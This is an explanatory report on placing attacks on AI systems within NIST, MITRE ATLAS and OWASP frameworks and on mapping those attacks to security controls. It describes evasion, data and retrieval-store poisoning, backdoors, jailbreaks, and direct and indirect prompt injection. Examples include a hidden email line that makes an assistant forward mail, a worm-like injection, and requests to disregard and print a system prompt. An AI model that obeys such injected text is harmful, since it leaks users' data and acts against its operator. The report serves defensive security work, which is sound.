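# Placing attacks on AI systems within cybersecurity control frameworks

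## What are security teams trying to organise, and within what?

Cybersecurity is the protection of computer systems, and the information in them, from people who want to steal that information, alter it or stop others from using it. Many organisations base this work on a control framework, an organised list of security outcomes or safeguards shared by executives, engineers and auditors. These frameworks developed around conventional software, in which a programmer writes the rules. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, which gives attackers openings that conventional software doesn't. They can craft an input that the trained system misclassifies, or corrupt the data before training.

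The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, calls the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. Its taxonomy (NIST, 2025) separates attacks that exploit the statistical nature of a model from attacks on the underlying platform, which it leaves to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. A security team already knows how to classify the theft of a password to the server that hosts a fraud-detection model, but how to classify an attack that works through the model's learned behaviour is much less settled.

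### Four attacks and what each one needs

NIST classifies attacks partly by the stage at which the attacker strikes and the capability the attacker needs. Capability is the more practical criterion for defenders, since many safeguards work by taking it away.

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. Suppose a company screens incoming files with a model that separates malware from harmless programs. The attacker pads or rearranges a malicious file until the model scores it as harmless, while making sure the program still runs. This is harder than changing pixels in a photograph, where almost any small change leaves a valid picture. The attacker needs control of the input once the model is deployed. Full knowledge of the model helps but isn't necessary. NIST reports that recent techniques can succeed with fairly few trial queries, typically under 1,000. Real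 attackers may use simpler methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than running optimisation algorithms.

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. In an early case from 2008, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email, and a spam filter trained on those messages began to flag real mail as spam. If this happens often enough, people switch the filter off. The attacker must be able to insert or modify some of the training examples before or during training, but this doesn't always require a break-in. Some malware classifiers learn from files that anyone can submit to a threat-intelligence platform.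 Some large web datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can replace what the next person downloads. The attacker also doesn't always need to control the labels, which mark each training example as, say, malicious or benign. In what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, the tampered examples cause harm even though someone else labels them.

The remaining two attacks concern large language models, which generate text in response to a prompt. A company that builds an application on such a model usually writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the software places before the user's input. In direct prompt injection, the user's input makes the model depart from those instructions. For example, a customer of an online shop might tell its support chatbot to disregard its earlier instructions and print them out. The attacker is a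 user with access to the input box, and the attack takes place at the deployment stage. Even crude requests can work. NIST cites research in which a small, fixed set of queries, such as a request to repeat every sentence in the conversation, extracted more than 60% of system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. Direct prompt injection overlaps with the better-known term "jailbreak", but NIST reserves that term for attempts to get round restrictions on what a model may output, whereas a direct prompt injection might aim at private data or at the tools behind the chatbot.

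Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content that the model retrieves. For example, an attacker might email someone whose assistant summarises their messages, and include a line, perhaps in invisible text, telling the assistant to forward certain emails to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary, the software places the message in the model's prompt, and the model follows the instruction. The attacker needs no direct access to the assistant, only the ability to write to something it will later read, which for an email inbox means knowing the address. This attack also occurs at the deployment stage, but here the user is the victim rather than the attacker. It is most serious in agentic applications, where a model chooses and invokes tools as well as producing text, because an injected instruction can then become an action. NIST describes a version that spreads like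 a worm, in which the malicious email contains an instruction to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list.

### Controls, and the documents that hold them

A control is a technical or organisational safeguard that an organisation can implement and an assessor can check. For example, requiring staff to use a password and a second factor to log in to the payroll system is a control. It contributes to the outcome that only authorised people can reach payroll data, and other controls may contribute to the same outcome. Frameworks differ in whether they list controls or outcomes, which matters a good deal when matching an attack to an entry.

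NIST publishes both a control catalogue and a framework of outcomes. A control catalogue is a long list of safeguards to choose from, and the standard American example is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known to practitioners as SP 800-53. Version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) (NIST, 2024) sets out 106 outcomes, called subcategories, and leaves each organisation to decide how to achieve them. A separate set of online mappings, the Informative References, connects the outcomes to controls and other standards. These connections are loose by design. NIST gives the example that one SP 800-53 control may be only one of many references needed to achieve one subcategory.

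No organisation treats all of this as equally urgent, so organisations use profiles and overlays to narrow it down. A profile selects and prioritises a framework's outcomes for one context. A company can write a Current Profile of what it achieves today and a Target Profile of what it wants to achieve, then plan how to close the gap. A Community Profile sets priorities for a whole sector, technology or type of threat. An overlay adapts a control catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview* describes it as a set of controls, enhancements and supporting details such as parameter values, which an organisation may derive by tailoring a standard baseline or build independently. An overlay for factory machinery, for instance, might replace a control that assumes weekly restarts. NIST is preparing both profiles and overlays for AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues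 (2025) drafted a Community Profile in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* and mentioned a companion series of SP 800-53 overlays.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026), whose risk process draws on NIST's, sets out six steps: define the system, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorise the system and monitor it. The system owner documents the chosen controls in a security plan. An assessor checks whether the controls work as intended and reports on the system's strengths, weaknesses and risks. An authorising officer, usually the chief information security officer, reads these documents and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The officer can approve the system, approve it with limits on its functions or an expiry date, or refuse.

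The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and handles incidents, and it works with the same controls every day. For the payroll login, the team that manages user accounts owns the control and keeps evidence, such as an export of the login settings. The SOC writes an alert that fires when a login succeeds without a second factor. At audit time, an assessor compares the settings, the login records and the written rule. Much of a framework's value to a security team comes from this routine, which requires every control to have an owner and a record that another person can inspect.

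### The six functions

The CSF groups its outcomes into six functions. A mid-sized firm worried about ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment, can illustrate all six.

Govern covers strategy, policy and responsibility. The firm's directors decide how many days without payroll they could tolerate and name the person who answers for it. Identify covers knowing what there is to protect and what threatens it, so the firm keeps an inventory of its laptops, servers and software. Protect covers safeguards, such as a rule that clerks can open only the folders their work requires. Detect covers finding and analysing possible attacks, such as when the SOC notices one account rewriting thousands of files at three in the morning. Respond covers acting on an incident, such as when the SOC cuts the infected machine off from the network. Recover covers restoring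 normal operations, so the firm reloads its files from backup and confirms that payroll runs normally.

NIST's functions sort security work by its purpose, so an object or an attack can correctly appear under several of them. For example, NIST puts creating and testing backups under Protect, and checking a backup's integrity before restoration under Recover.

### Three orderings that look alike

The six functions describe what defenders do, and NIST says an organisation should address them concurrently. Governing, identifying, protecting and detecting go on all the time, while the means to respond and recover stay ready. People often read the functions from left to right as a timeline, but NIST warns that their order implies no sequence.

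The AI lifecycle describes the stages of building and running the system, from design and data collection through training and testing to deployment, operation and retirement. These stages happen in order, although organisations loop back through them whenever they retrain. With generative AI, different companies often handle different stages. One gathers data and trains a general model, another adapts it, and a third builds the application.

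Security teams are also trying to organise the attacker's sequence of steps, from studying the target, through gaining some form of access and preparing the malicious material, to the final effect. MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, covers this sequence.

Data poisoning falls at a different point in each ordering. In the lifecycle, the tampering happens at data collection, before training, while the harm appears in operation, possibly months later and in another company's product. In the attacker's sequence of steps, its position depends on the goal. The spam-filter attacker is finished once the bad messages are in the training set, and only has to wait. Someone who plants a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model misclassify any input containing it, still has to present that pattern to the deployed model, so poisoning is a middle step. NIST notes that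 backdoor attacks are the only ones in the research literature that require control of both training data and later inputs. A defender therefore has two chances to interrupt a backdoor attack, but in the spam case the attacker takes no further action after training that a defender could catch.

Among the six functions, poisoning has no single home at all. The CSF outcomes never mention it, so anyone who places it there has to read general wording against a particular attack. A reasonable reading spreads it widely:

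| Function | CSF outcome, in brief | What it could mean for poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Security requirements in supplier contracts | The data vendor must document where its examples came from |
| Identify | Inventories of data and its metadata | The firm knows which datasets trained which model |
| Protect | Integrity of stored data | Only named staff can change the training set |
| Detect | Monitoring of software, runtime environments and their data | The SOC receives an alert when the model's error rate jumps |
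| Respond | Containment and root-cause analysis | Engineers withdraw the model and trace the bad examples |
| Recover | Integrity checks before restoration | Engineers confirm that the older model predates the tampering |

Some of these placements are weaker than they look. Monitoring a model's accuracy usually reveals poisoning that degrades it across the board, as NIST points out. But targeted poisoning changes the model's output on only a few chosen inputs, so an overall error rate could easily miss it. The entry for Recover is also weaker than it looks, because a conventional integrity check confirms only that nobody has altered a backup since its creation, and a model trained on poisoned data before it was backed up would pass.

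Mixing up the orderings causes practical problems. A firm that files poisoning under "training" may hand it entirely to its data scientists, leaving the security operations centre with no alert and no plan for taking the model out of service. If a firm reads Protect as "before launch" and Detect as "after launch", it may never think to monitor changes to its training data, where the attack takes place.

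### Why these weaknesses resist patching

Ordinary vulnerability management assumes that a flaw can be traced to a specific place in the code. Someone finds the faulty code, the vendor issues a patch, the firm installs it, and the team closes the ticket. In SQL injection, the textbook example, a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can get the database to run it. The proper fix is a parameterised query, which keeps the visitor's text separate from the command whatever that text contains.

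Prompt injection looks like the same mistake as SQL injection, and NIST compares the two because in both cases data and instructions travel in one channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C accepts the surface resemblance but considers the comparison dangerous. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides in the CV an instruction to approve it. A database engine distinguishes internally between commands and values, and parameterised queries enforce that distinction. A language model has no such distinction, since it predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. Developers can train it to favour their instructions or mark off the untrusted text, but neither method adds the missing distinction to the underlying mechanism.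 He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He and NIST largely agree about the cause, but he worries that the analogy will lead web developers to assume a cure exists and only needs to be installed.

Evasion and poisoning pose a related problem, because there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. A model's tendency to misclassify a doctored file lies in numerical parameters that were all set together during training. Retraining can help, but NIST reports that it tends to reduce accuracy on normal inputs, and that the field has a long record of defences that fell to stronger attacks. One group of researchers circumvented 13. Some methods give mathematical guarantees within limits, such as a maximum size of alteration. But for the widely used learning algorithms in general, there are no security proofs of the kind cryptographers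 rely on, and NIST describes most mitigations as empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they appear to work.

Many of the problems around an AI system are conventional and fixable, including excessive permissions that let an injected sentence cause a mailbox to be forwarded. David C puts most of his hope in ordinary software limits on what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. But the weakness in the model remains, so a security team's control against one of these four attacks will often only reduce its likelihood or its damage. Someone must then accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after controls. If an organisation can't tolerate that risk, David C suggests, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

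## How are attacks on machine learning catalogued?

To connect attacks to controls, a security team first needs a list of attacks. Three organisations publish the main ones. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATLAS, which breaks attacks into steps. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on secure software, produces ranked lists of ten risks. Because the entries in these lists are different kinds of things, two teams with identical safeguards can report quite different results if they use different lists.

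### NIST and the attacker's position

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy that supplied the definitions of the four attacks, divides the field into predictive and generative AI. Predictive AI classifies or scores things, as a malware scanner does, while generative AI produces text, images or other content. Within each category, the taxonomy sorts attacks by the lifecycle stage at which they occur, the attacker's objective, the capabilities the attacker needs and how much the attacker knows about the model.

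Attacks on predictive systems have three objectives. An attack on availability makes the system useless, an attack on integrity makes it produce a wrong result that suits the attacker, and an attack on privacy extracts information about the model or its training data. Generative AI adds a fourth, misuse, in which the attacker wants output the operator has forbidden.

Suppose a thief wants a bank's fraud model to approve a payment on a stolen card. The thief is attacking the integrity of the model's output, controls only the input, and acts after deployment, so this is evasion. If the thief can only submit payments and watch the results, NIST calls the attack black-box. If an insider has given the thief the model, it is white-box. Limiting repeated attempts could slow the black-box thief, but the white-box thief can test payments on a copy of the model without submitting them to the bank.

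Sorting attacks by objective also splits data poisoning into several classes. The 2008 attack on spam filters was availability poisoning because it aimed to make people give up on the filter. Tampering with the same training set so that one sender's mail always gets through is an attack on integrity, which NIST classifies as targeted poisoning.

The taxonomy has little to say about how often each attack happens, or about what an intruder does before and after it.

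### MITRE ATLAS and the attacker's steps

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of how intruders behave inside ordinary computer networks. Both are laid out as a matrix. Each column is a tactic, a goal the attacker has at that point, such as getting in or avoiding detection. The column lists techniques, which are methods for achieving that goal. ATLAS also contains mitigations, and case studies that list the techniques used in a particular attack.

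CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes a case study of a 2020 exercise by Microsoft's red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems. The team targeted a model that allocated cloud resources automatically. They sent it enough queries to build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it mishandled, then used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. NIST's taxonomy would separate this into model extraction and evasion, whereas ATLAS presents it as one sequence of steps, so a defender can consider whether anyone would have noticed each step.

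Fourteen of the 16 tactics in ATLAS come from ATT&CK, because much of an attack on an AI system is ordinary intrusion. The two additions are AI Model Access, which covers how the attacker reaches the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as training a copy or crafting a deceptive input. A technique can serve several tactics. For example, MITRE lists Evade AI Model under initial access, defence evasion and impact, since getting a file past a scanner may be the first step of an attack or its final goal.

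The tactics that ATLAS shares with ATT&CK can diverge. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). The May 2026 ATLAS release, archived in AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), still has Defense Evasion as a single tactic. A SOC that tags alerts with both catalogues has to reconcile them by hand.

That release, version 2026.05, dates from 27 May 2026. It contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 57 case studies, and EC-Council, a certification body, counts 35 mitigations. Some descriptions give 170 techniques because they include sub-techniques, which are more specific variants. A percentage of ATLAS covered is therefore clear only if the total used is stated.

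They should also state which ATLAS release they used. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives a total of 66 techniques for September 2025. A team with controls for 33 of those could have claimed 50% coverage then, but only about 33% eight months later if none of its controls applied to the added techniques, even though nothing had got worse. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE has moved to monthly releases, so this will keep happening. They credit much of the recent growth to a project with banks, software companies and security vendors that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The size of ATLAS therefore depends partly on who contributes, and doesn't measure how many attacks occur.

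Criminals have not used every technique in the catalogue. Since September 2025, MITRE has graded techniques by maturity. "Feasible" means a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it. CyberDefenders presents the case studies as real attacks on real systems, but this is only loosely true of Microsoft's exercise, which involved no hostile party. For a team deciding what to monitor first, the maturity grade is probably more useful than the number of case studies.

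### OWASP and the ranked risks

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models. OWASP (2026) replaced the 2025 edition on 3 August 2026, though many teams still have the older edition in their documents. The new edition keeps most of the subjects and renumbers eight of the ten. The last column below roughly classifies what each entry names.

| 2026 | 2025 | Entry | What it names |
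|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | LLM01 | Prompt Injection | An attack |
| LLM02 | LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | A consequence |
| LLM03 | LLM06 | Excessive Agency | A weakness |
| LLM04 | LLM03 | Supply Chain | A route into the system |
| LLM05 | LLM04 | Data and Model Poisoning | An attack |
| LLM06 | LLM10 | Unbounded Consumption | A weakness and its cost |
| LLM07 | LLM09 | Misinformation | A consequence, often with no attacker |
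| LLM08 | LLM07 | Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | A consequence |
| LLM09 | LLM08 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | A weakness |
| LLM10 | LLM05 | Improper Output Handling | A weakness |

An identifier without a year is now close to useless. Respan, a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, points out that LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 but means Unbounded Consumption in 2026.

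Earlier editions ranked the risks by a vote among practitioners. For the 2026 edition, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of these incidents had enough detail to classify. The vote made up three-quarters of the final weight and the incidents one-quarter. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, reports that the project leaders said they didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

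Voters ranked prompt injection first, but on incident counts alone it would have missed OWASP's top ten. OWASP says this is because teams fight it so hard that few clean examples reach a public database. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

That seems too strong, because the count would also be low if companies rarely reported a misbehaving chatbot to databases that mostly track flaws in products, and the numbers don't show which explanation is right. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the project, also thinks that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to recognise them, according to ReversingLabs. Prompt injection's first place is best read as expert opinion. The rise of Excessive Agency from sixth to third has better support, since the vote and the incidents both pointed that way.

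Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. But a model may confidently give a wrong answer without being attacked, so this finding is better evidence about reliability than about hostile activity.

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 came out in December 2025. OWASP (2025) credits hundreds of experts and says it designed the entries in response to incidents, such as hidden prompts that turned assistants into tools for stealing data. Wilson says the LLM list of August 2026 was the first for which the project had enough incident data to affect its decisions, so the earlier agentic ranking presumably rests on judgment, with incidents as illustrations. OWASP divides the two lists by the model's role, which is a component of an application in the LLM list and an actor with tools and memory in the agentic list. Many incidents are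 borderline, and OWASP advises reading both lists.

### Where the four attacks appear

| Attack | NIST | ATLAS | OWASP LLM 2026 | OWASP LLM 2025 | OWASP Agentic 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | NISTAML.022 | AML.T0015, Evade AI Model | None | None | None |
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013, with .023 for backdoors and .024 for targeted attacks | AML.T0020, Poison Training Data | LLM05 | LLM04 | No direct entry |
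| Direct prompt injection | NISTAML.018 | AML.T0051.000 | LLM01 | LLM01 | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack |
| Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 | AML.T0051.001 | LLM01 | LLM01 | ASI01, and ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning, if it persists |

The cells for evasion are empty because of OWASP's scope. A firm that uses only the OWASP lists will find nothing about files altered to evade its malware classifier, even if that classifier is its most important model.

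OWASP also gives direct and indirect injection the same number. This makes sense for a developer, who has to distrust everything that enters the prompt. It is less helpful to an analyst handling an alert, because the user is the suspect in a direct injection and the victim in an indirect one.

The lists differ more in how they classify a single incident. One example is the email assistant that reads a hidden instruction and forwards private messages to a stranger. NIST puts this in one class, indirect prompt injection, with privacy as the objective. ATLAS breaks it into a chain of techniques, from preparing the text to sending the data out. The OWASP LLM list has three relevant entries, because the attacker injected a prompt (LLM01), the assistant had permission to send mail anywhere (LLM03), and private information got out (LLM02).

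Now suppose the firm stops the assistant from sending mail to outside addresses. It has made progress on two of the three relevant OWASP entries, Excessive Agency and Disclosure. In ATLAS, it has blocked the last step of the chain. Under NIST's scheme, the attack is as feasible as before because the model will still follow the hidden instruction, but the attacker gains less. All three descriptions are accurate, but a manager who sees only the OWASP list could easily believe that the firm has dealt with most of the problem.

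### A poisoned document in a retrieval store

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches a store of documents for passages related to the user's question and puts them in the prompt. An attacker who can add a document to the store can influence the answers. Catalogues differ on whether this counts as data poisoning or indirect prompt injection, and the classification also depends on what the document contains.

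Suppose the document is a fake notice about a supplier's bank details. One version includes a hidden command telling the model to recommend an immediate transfer and not mention the change, which is indirect prompt injection on any reasonable definition. Another version just gives the wrong account number. It contains no instruction, so it isn't prompt injection, and the model does its job properly by repeating the number. It also isn't data poisoning in the sense of tampering with training data, because nobody trains a model on the notice.

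OWASP has broadened its categories to cover such cases. As Respan summarises the 2026 list, poisoning under LLM05 can occur anywhere an application ingests, retrieves or reuses data. LLM01 includes injections delivered through retrieved text. LLM09 covers attacks that exploit how the search software measures similarity between texts, which can work even when the document contains no instructions. A single fake notice could belong under all three. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* links poisoned retrieval data to ASI06 and attempts to redirect the agent to ASI01.

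MITRE gives the case its own technique, RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070), which can involve either false information or injected instructions. Vassilev and colleagues discuss it under indirect prompt injection, as knowledge base poisoning. MITRE's approach is the easiest to work with, because the analyst can record where the attacker put the material and add an injection technique if the document contains injected instructions.

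A good practical way to classify an attack is by the repair it requires. If an attacker has corrupted the training data, the firm may have to retrain the model or return to an older one. If the bad text is in a retrieval store, the firm can delete the document, rebuild the search index, and look for answers or stored memories that drew on it. A team that files the fake notice in the retrieval store under "data poisoning" could send it to the people who train models, even though the people who run the store could have removed it the same day.

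### A jailbreak

A jailbreak is an attempt to get around restrictions on what a model may output, for instance by presenting a request for weapon-making instructions as fiction. OWASP treats jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection (LLM01), while MITRE lists them separately as LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054). Vassilev and colleagues class them as direct prompting attacks.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap because both use text to make a model do something its operator didn't want, but either can occur without the other. A shopper who gets a support chatbot to reveal its system prompt has carried out a direct prompt injection without necessarily defeating any restriction on harmful content. Someone who gets a model with no application around it to produce the weapon recipe has jailbroken it, although there was no developer's prompt to override. A hidden instruction in an email might include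 jailbreak text to make the assistant more likely to comply, in which case both labels apply and ATLAS can record them as separate steps.

Separate labels for jailbreaks and indirect injections are useful to a SOC because the responses differ. After a jailbreak, staff will probably want to review the user's account and what the model produced. After an indirect injection, they need to find the message or web page that carried the instruction, and everyone else whose assistant may have read it. If both arrive in the same queue as "LLM01", an analyst has to work out which attack occurred each time.

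### Which list for which job

ATLAS gives the most structure for threat modelling, in which a team works out how someone might attack a system before anyone does. CyberDefenders suggests going through the ATLAS tactics one at a time and asking what each deployed system exposes. A public query interface exposes a model to copying and evasion, and retraining on user submissions exposes it to poisoning. NIST's categories help make the answers more precise and so easier to test. For example, "an attacker could evade the fraud model" might become "an attacker who can submit 500 payments and sees only approvals and refusals could evade the fraud model".

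ATLAS also suits detection work. Its techniques have stable identifiers, and MITRE publishes the data in formats that security tools can load. Someone still has to decide which log would show each behaviour and write the detection rule. In the Microsoft exercise, the red team could search its copy for weaknesses without touching the company's service, so that stage would leave little to detect. The SOC's best chance of detecting the attack is the earlier burst of queries, but CyberDefenders says that most teams don't log queries.

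MITRE has begun to help teams test their detection rules. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripted attacks that a SOC can run against its own systems to see whether its alerts fire. The first is a prompt injection attack on an organisation's chatbot, with a choice of models.

The OWASP lists work best as checklists for developers, who can act on "this assistant has permissions it doesn't need" without knowing any attacker's methods. For each of the ten entries, Respan recommends naming the application feature that makes it reachable, such as the retrieval system for LLM09. If the team can't name one, either the entry is out of scope or the team has forgotten part of the application. Some entries can't be tested through a chat window alone. Supply Chain and Poisoning require checking where the model and its data came from, and Respan advises reporting them as untested, rather than passed, if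 nobody checked.

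## How is an attack mapped to a control?

A mapping records a relationship between an item in one list and an item in another, for example between indirect prompt injection in ATLAS and a rule that limits where an email assistant may send mail. Someone who has read both lists can make one with little more than a spreadsheet. But many mappings record only that two items are related. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) gives the example of a mapping between a standard's identity governance control and AC-2, Account Management, in SP 800-53. A reader can't tell from it whether the two controls are equivalent, whether one is part of the other, or whether a firm must have one before it can have the other.

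NIST IR 8477, a report by Scarfone and colleagues, describes a three-step method. The mapper writes down the purpose of the mapping, chooses a style of relationship, and then judges the pairs one at a time. The statement of purpose covers who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of items it connects, in which direction, and how exhaustive it will be. For an AI system, it might read: "SOC analysts need to know which of our existing controls could interrupt an indirect prompt injection against the email assistant." The mapper can then skip evasion and any policy document that an analyst can't act on. The report recommends recording only the strongest direct relationships, because a mapping that includes every tenuous link isn't very useful.

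### Four styles of relationship

A concept crosswalk is the simplest style. It pairs items and adds nothing about how they relate. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) contains a ready example, a table that matches 15 threats to SP 800-53 controls:

| Threat | Example controls |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | SI-10 (input validation), AC-6 (least privilege), AC-3 (access enforcement) |
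| Data poisoning | SI-7 (software and information integrity), SR-3 (supply chain processes), SR-6 (supplier reviews) |
| Adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion | SI-4 (system monitoring), SI-10 (input validation), AT-2 (awareness training) |

The crosswalk is a reasonable place to start reading, but its three controls against prompt injection do different jobs. Input validation is meant to keep the malicious text out, while least privilege limits the damage once the model has followed it. It's unclear how awareness training would stop a malware classifier from misclassifying an altered file. The training may be for the people who review the classifier's output, but a crosswalk has no column to explain why a control was matched to an attack.

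A supportive mapping records how one item helps to achieve another, and the mapper can add one of three properties. Suppose a firm trains its own fraud model and stores a cryptographic fingerprint of the training set, so that staff can detect later changes. The fingerprint supports the CSF outcome of protecting the integrity of stored data. It is an "example of" how to achieve that outcome, because the firm could protect the data in other ways. A list of the firm's datasets is "integral to" the outcome of keeping a data inventory, because the inventory can't exist without it. The same list "precedes" tracing bad examples after a poisoning incident, because staff need a record of the datasets to trace them. This mapping style also has labels for identical wording, equivalent meaning and contradiction. Chatbots are a good place to look for contradictions, because a privacy rule might require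 the firm to delete users' prompts at once while a security rule requires it to keep them for investigators.

Set-theory mapping compares two items as if each were a collection of contents. The mapper chooses one of five relationships and states whether the comparison concerns wording, meaning or the result of carrying the items out. The basis can change the answer. Two NIST frameworks have almost the same outcome on managing credentials, except that one has "users" where the other has "individuals". By wording they only intersect, but by meaning they may be equal. The style suits lists of the same kind, so it works well for comparing attack catalogues. A comparison by meaning might come out like this:

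| First item | Relationship | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection (NIST) | Equal to | Indirect prompt injection (ATLAS) |
| Direct prompt injection (NIST) | Subset of | LLM01, Prompt Injection (OWASP 2026) |
| LLM01, Prompt Injection (OWASP 2026) | Superset of | LLM Jailbreak (ATLAS) |
| RAG Poisoning (ATLAS) | Intersects with | Indirect prompt injection (NIST) |
| Evade AI Model (ATLAS) | No relationship | LLM06, Unbounded Consumption (OWASP 2026) |

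RAG poisoning and indirect injection only intersect, because a fake notice planted in a retrieval store may contain no instruction, and an email carrying a malicious instruction may never enter a retrieval store. Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set-theory style of mapping when few pairs merely intersect. Software can convert "subset of" into "supports (integral to)" and "equal" into "equivalent", but it can't convert "intersects with". A person has to review those pairs again because the mapper hasn't recorded what overlaps.

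Structural mapping copies an existing hierarchy. In ATLAS, LLM Prompt Injection is the parent of two more specific techniques, direct and indirect injection. This is the most objective style of mapping because the mapper exercises no judgment, but it does not help determine whether a control matched to the parent technique works against both of the more specific ones.

None of the labels in these four styles means "mitigates". A check on training data neither supports data poisoning nor is a subset of it. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, saying that their approach cannot map a technology's components to catalogued threats and countermeasures, and they allow custom styles. A team can fall back on a crosswalk, or restate the attack as an outcome, such as "nobody can alter the training data unnoticed", and record which controls support that outcome. The Secure Controls Framework's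 *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) stretches the existing labels instead, using the set-theory style to relate ATT&CK techniques to the framework's controls. Anyone using it has to read the labels loosely, since an attack and a safeguard have no contents in common.

### From ATT&CK techniques to SP 800-53

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded research organisation, maps attacks to controls. Its *NIST 800-53 Controls to ATT&CK Mappings* contains more than 6,300 pairs, each linking a control to an attack technique. To produce them, analysts start with an ATT&CK technique and the mitigations ATT&CK lists for it. They look for SP 800-53 controls that serve the same purpose as those mitigations, review the selection, and record each pair that remains. They then repeat the process for the sub-techniques.

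The Center's *Mapping Methodology* works through the example of OS Credential Dumping (T1003), in which an intruder extracts login details from a computer's operating system. It maps the technique to six controls: access enforcement (AC-3), information flow enforcement (AC-4), baseline configuration (CM-2), configuration settings (CM-6), vulnerability scanning (RA-5) and system monitoring (SI-4). It maps the same six to the sub-technique of reading credentials from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins.

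The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Mapping Scope* excludes management controls, which mostly concern an organisation's own policies and procedures, and controls that only monitor an attacker. The second rule evidently has exceptions, since system monitoring is listed for credential dumping. Because of these exclusions, a firm that used the pairs to fill in the six functions would find Govern nearly empty and Detect thin, whatever its actual defences.

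A few general controls account for a large share of the mappings. In the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's counts for an older ATT&CK release, eight configuration-management controls appear in 946 mappings, about 118 each, while 18 access controls appear in 1,075, about 60 each. A firm that configures its servers well can therefore fill much of the ATT&CK matrix with a few controls. Good configuration does hinder many attacks, but the number of filled cells is a poor guide to how many separate defences an attacker would meet.

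### Scoring protection, detection and response

For commercial platforms, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense also grades each pairing of a security feature with an attack technique. The Center's *Methodology Overview* sets out five steps, in which the analyst identifies the platform's security features, studies what each does, finds the techniques it can mitigate, scores its effectiveness, and writes the mapping. The analyst scores each feature using the Center's *Scoring Rubric*, which treats protection, detection and response separately. Below, "reach" means the share of a technique's behaviour that the feature deals with. The Center calls this coverage, but it is different from the share of attacks that have a control.

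| Score | Protect | Detect | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Low reach | Low or uncertain reach | Gives the analyst more information |
| Partial | Medium to high reach, acting within hours or days | Medium to high reach, but slow or of doubtful accuracy | Contains the incident |
| Significant | High reach, acting within seconds or minutes | High reach, fast, with few false alarms or misses | Removes the threat |

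The Center hasn't scored attacks on AI, but its rubric would separate controls that a crosswalk treats alike. Comparing training files with their stored fingerprints weekly could score no higher than "partial" for detection, however thorough the check, because an attacker might have days before anyone noticed. If a poisoned document turned up in a retrieval store, attaching an ATLAS identifier to the alert would score "minimal" for response, suspending the assistant's access to the store would score "partial", and deleting the document would score "significant".

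Low reach overrides every other factor in the score. A feature that works very well against one sub-technique but does nothing about most of the others may get only "minimal" for the parent technique. The Center lets the assessor decide how far to lower the score. It also tells assessors to think twice before giving a sub-technique a minimal score, and to leave the pair out if nobody would really use the feature against that sub-technique.

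These grades apply to Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Microsoft 365 and Intel's vPro hardware. The pairs in the larger SP 800-53 mapping have no grades, so a user knows that a control is relevant but not how much it helps.

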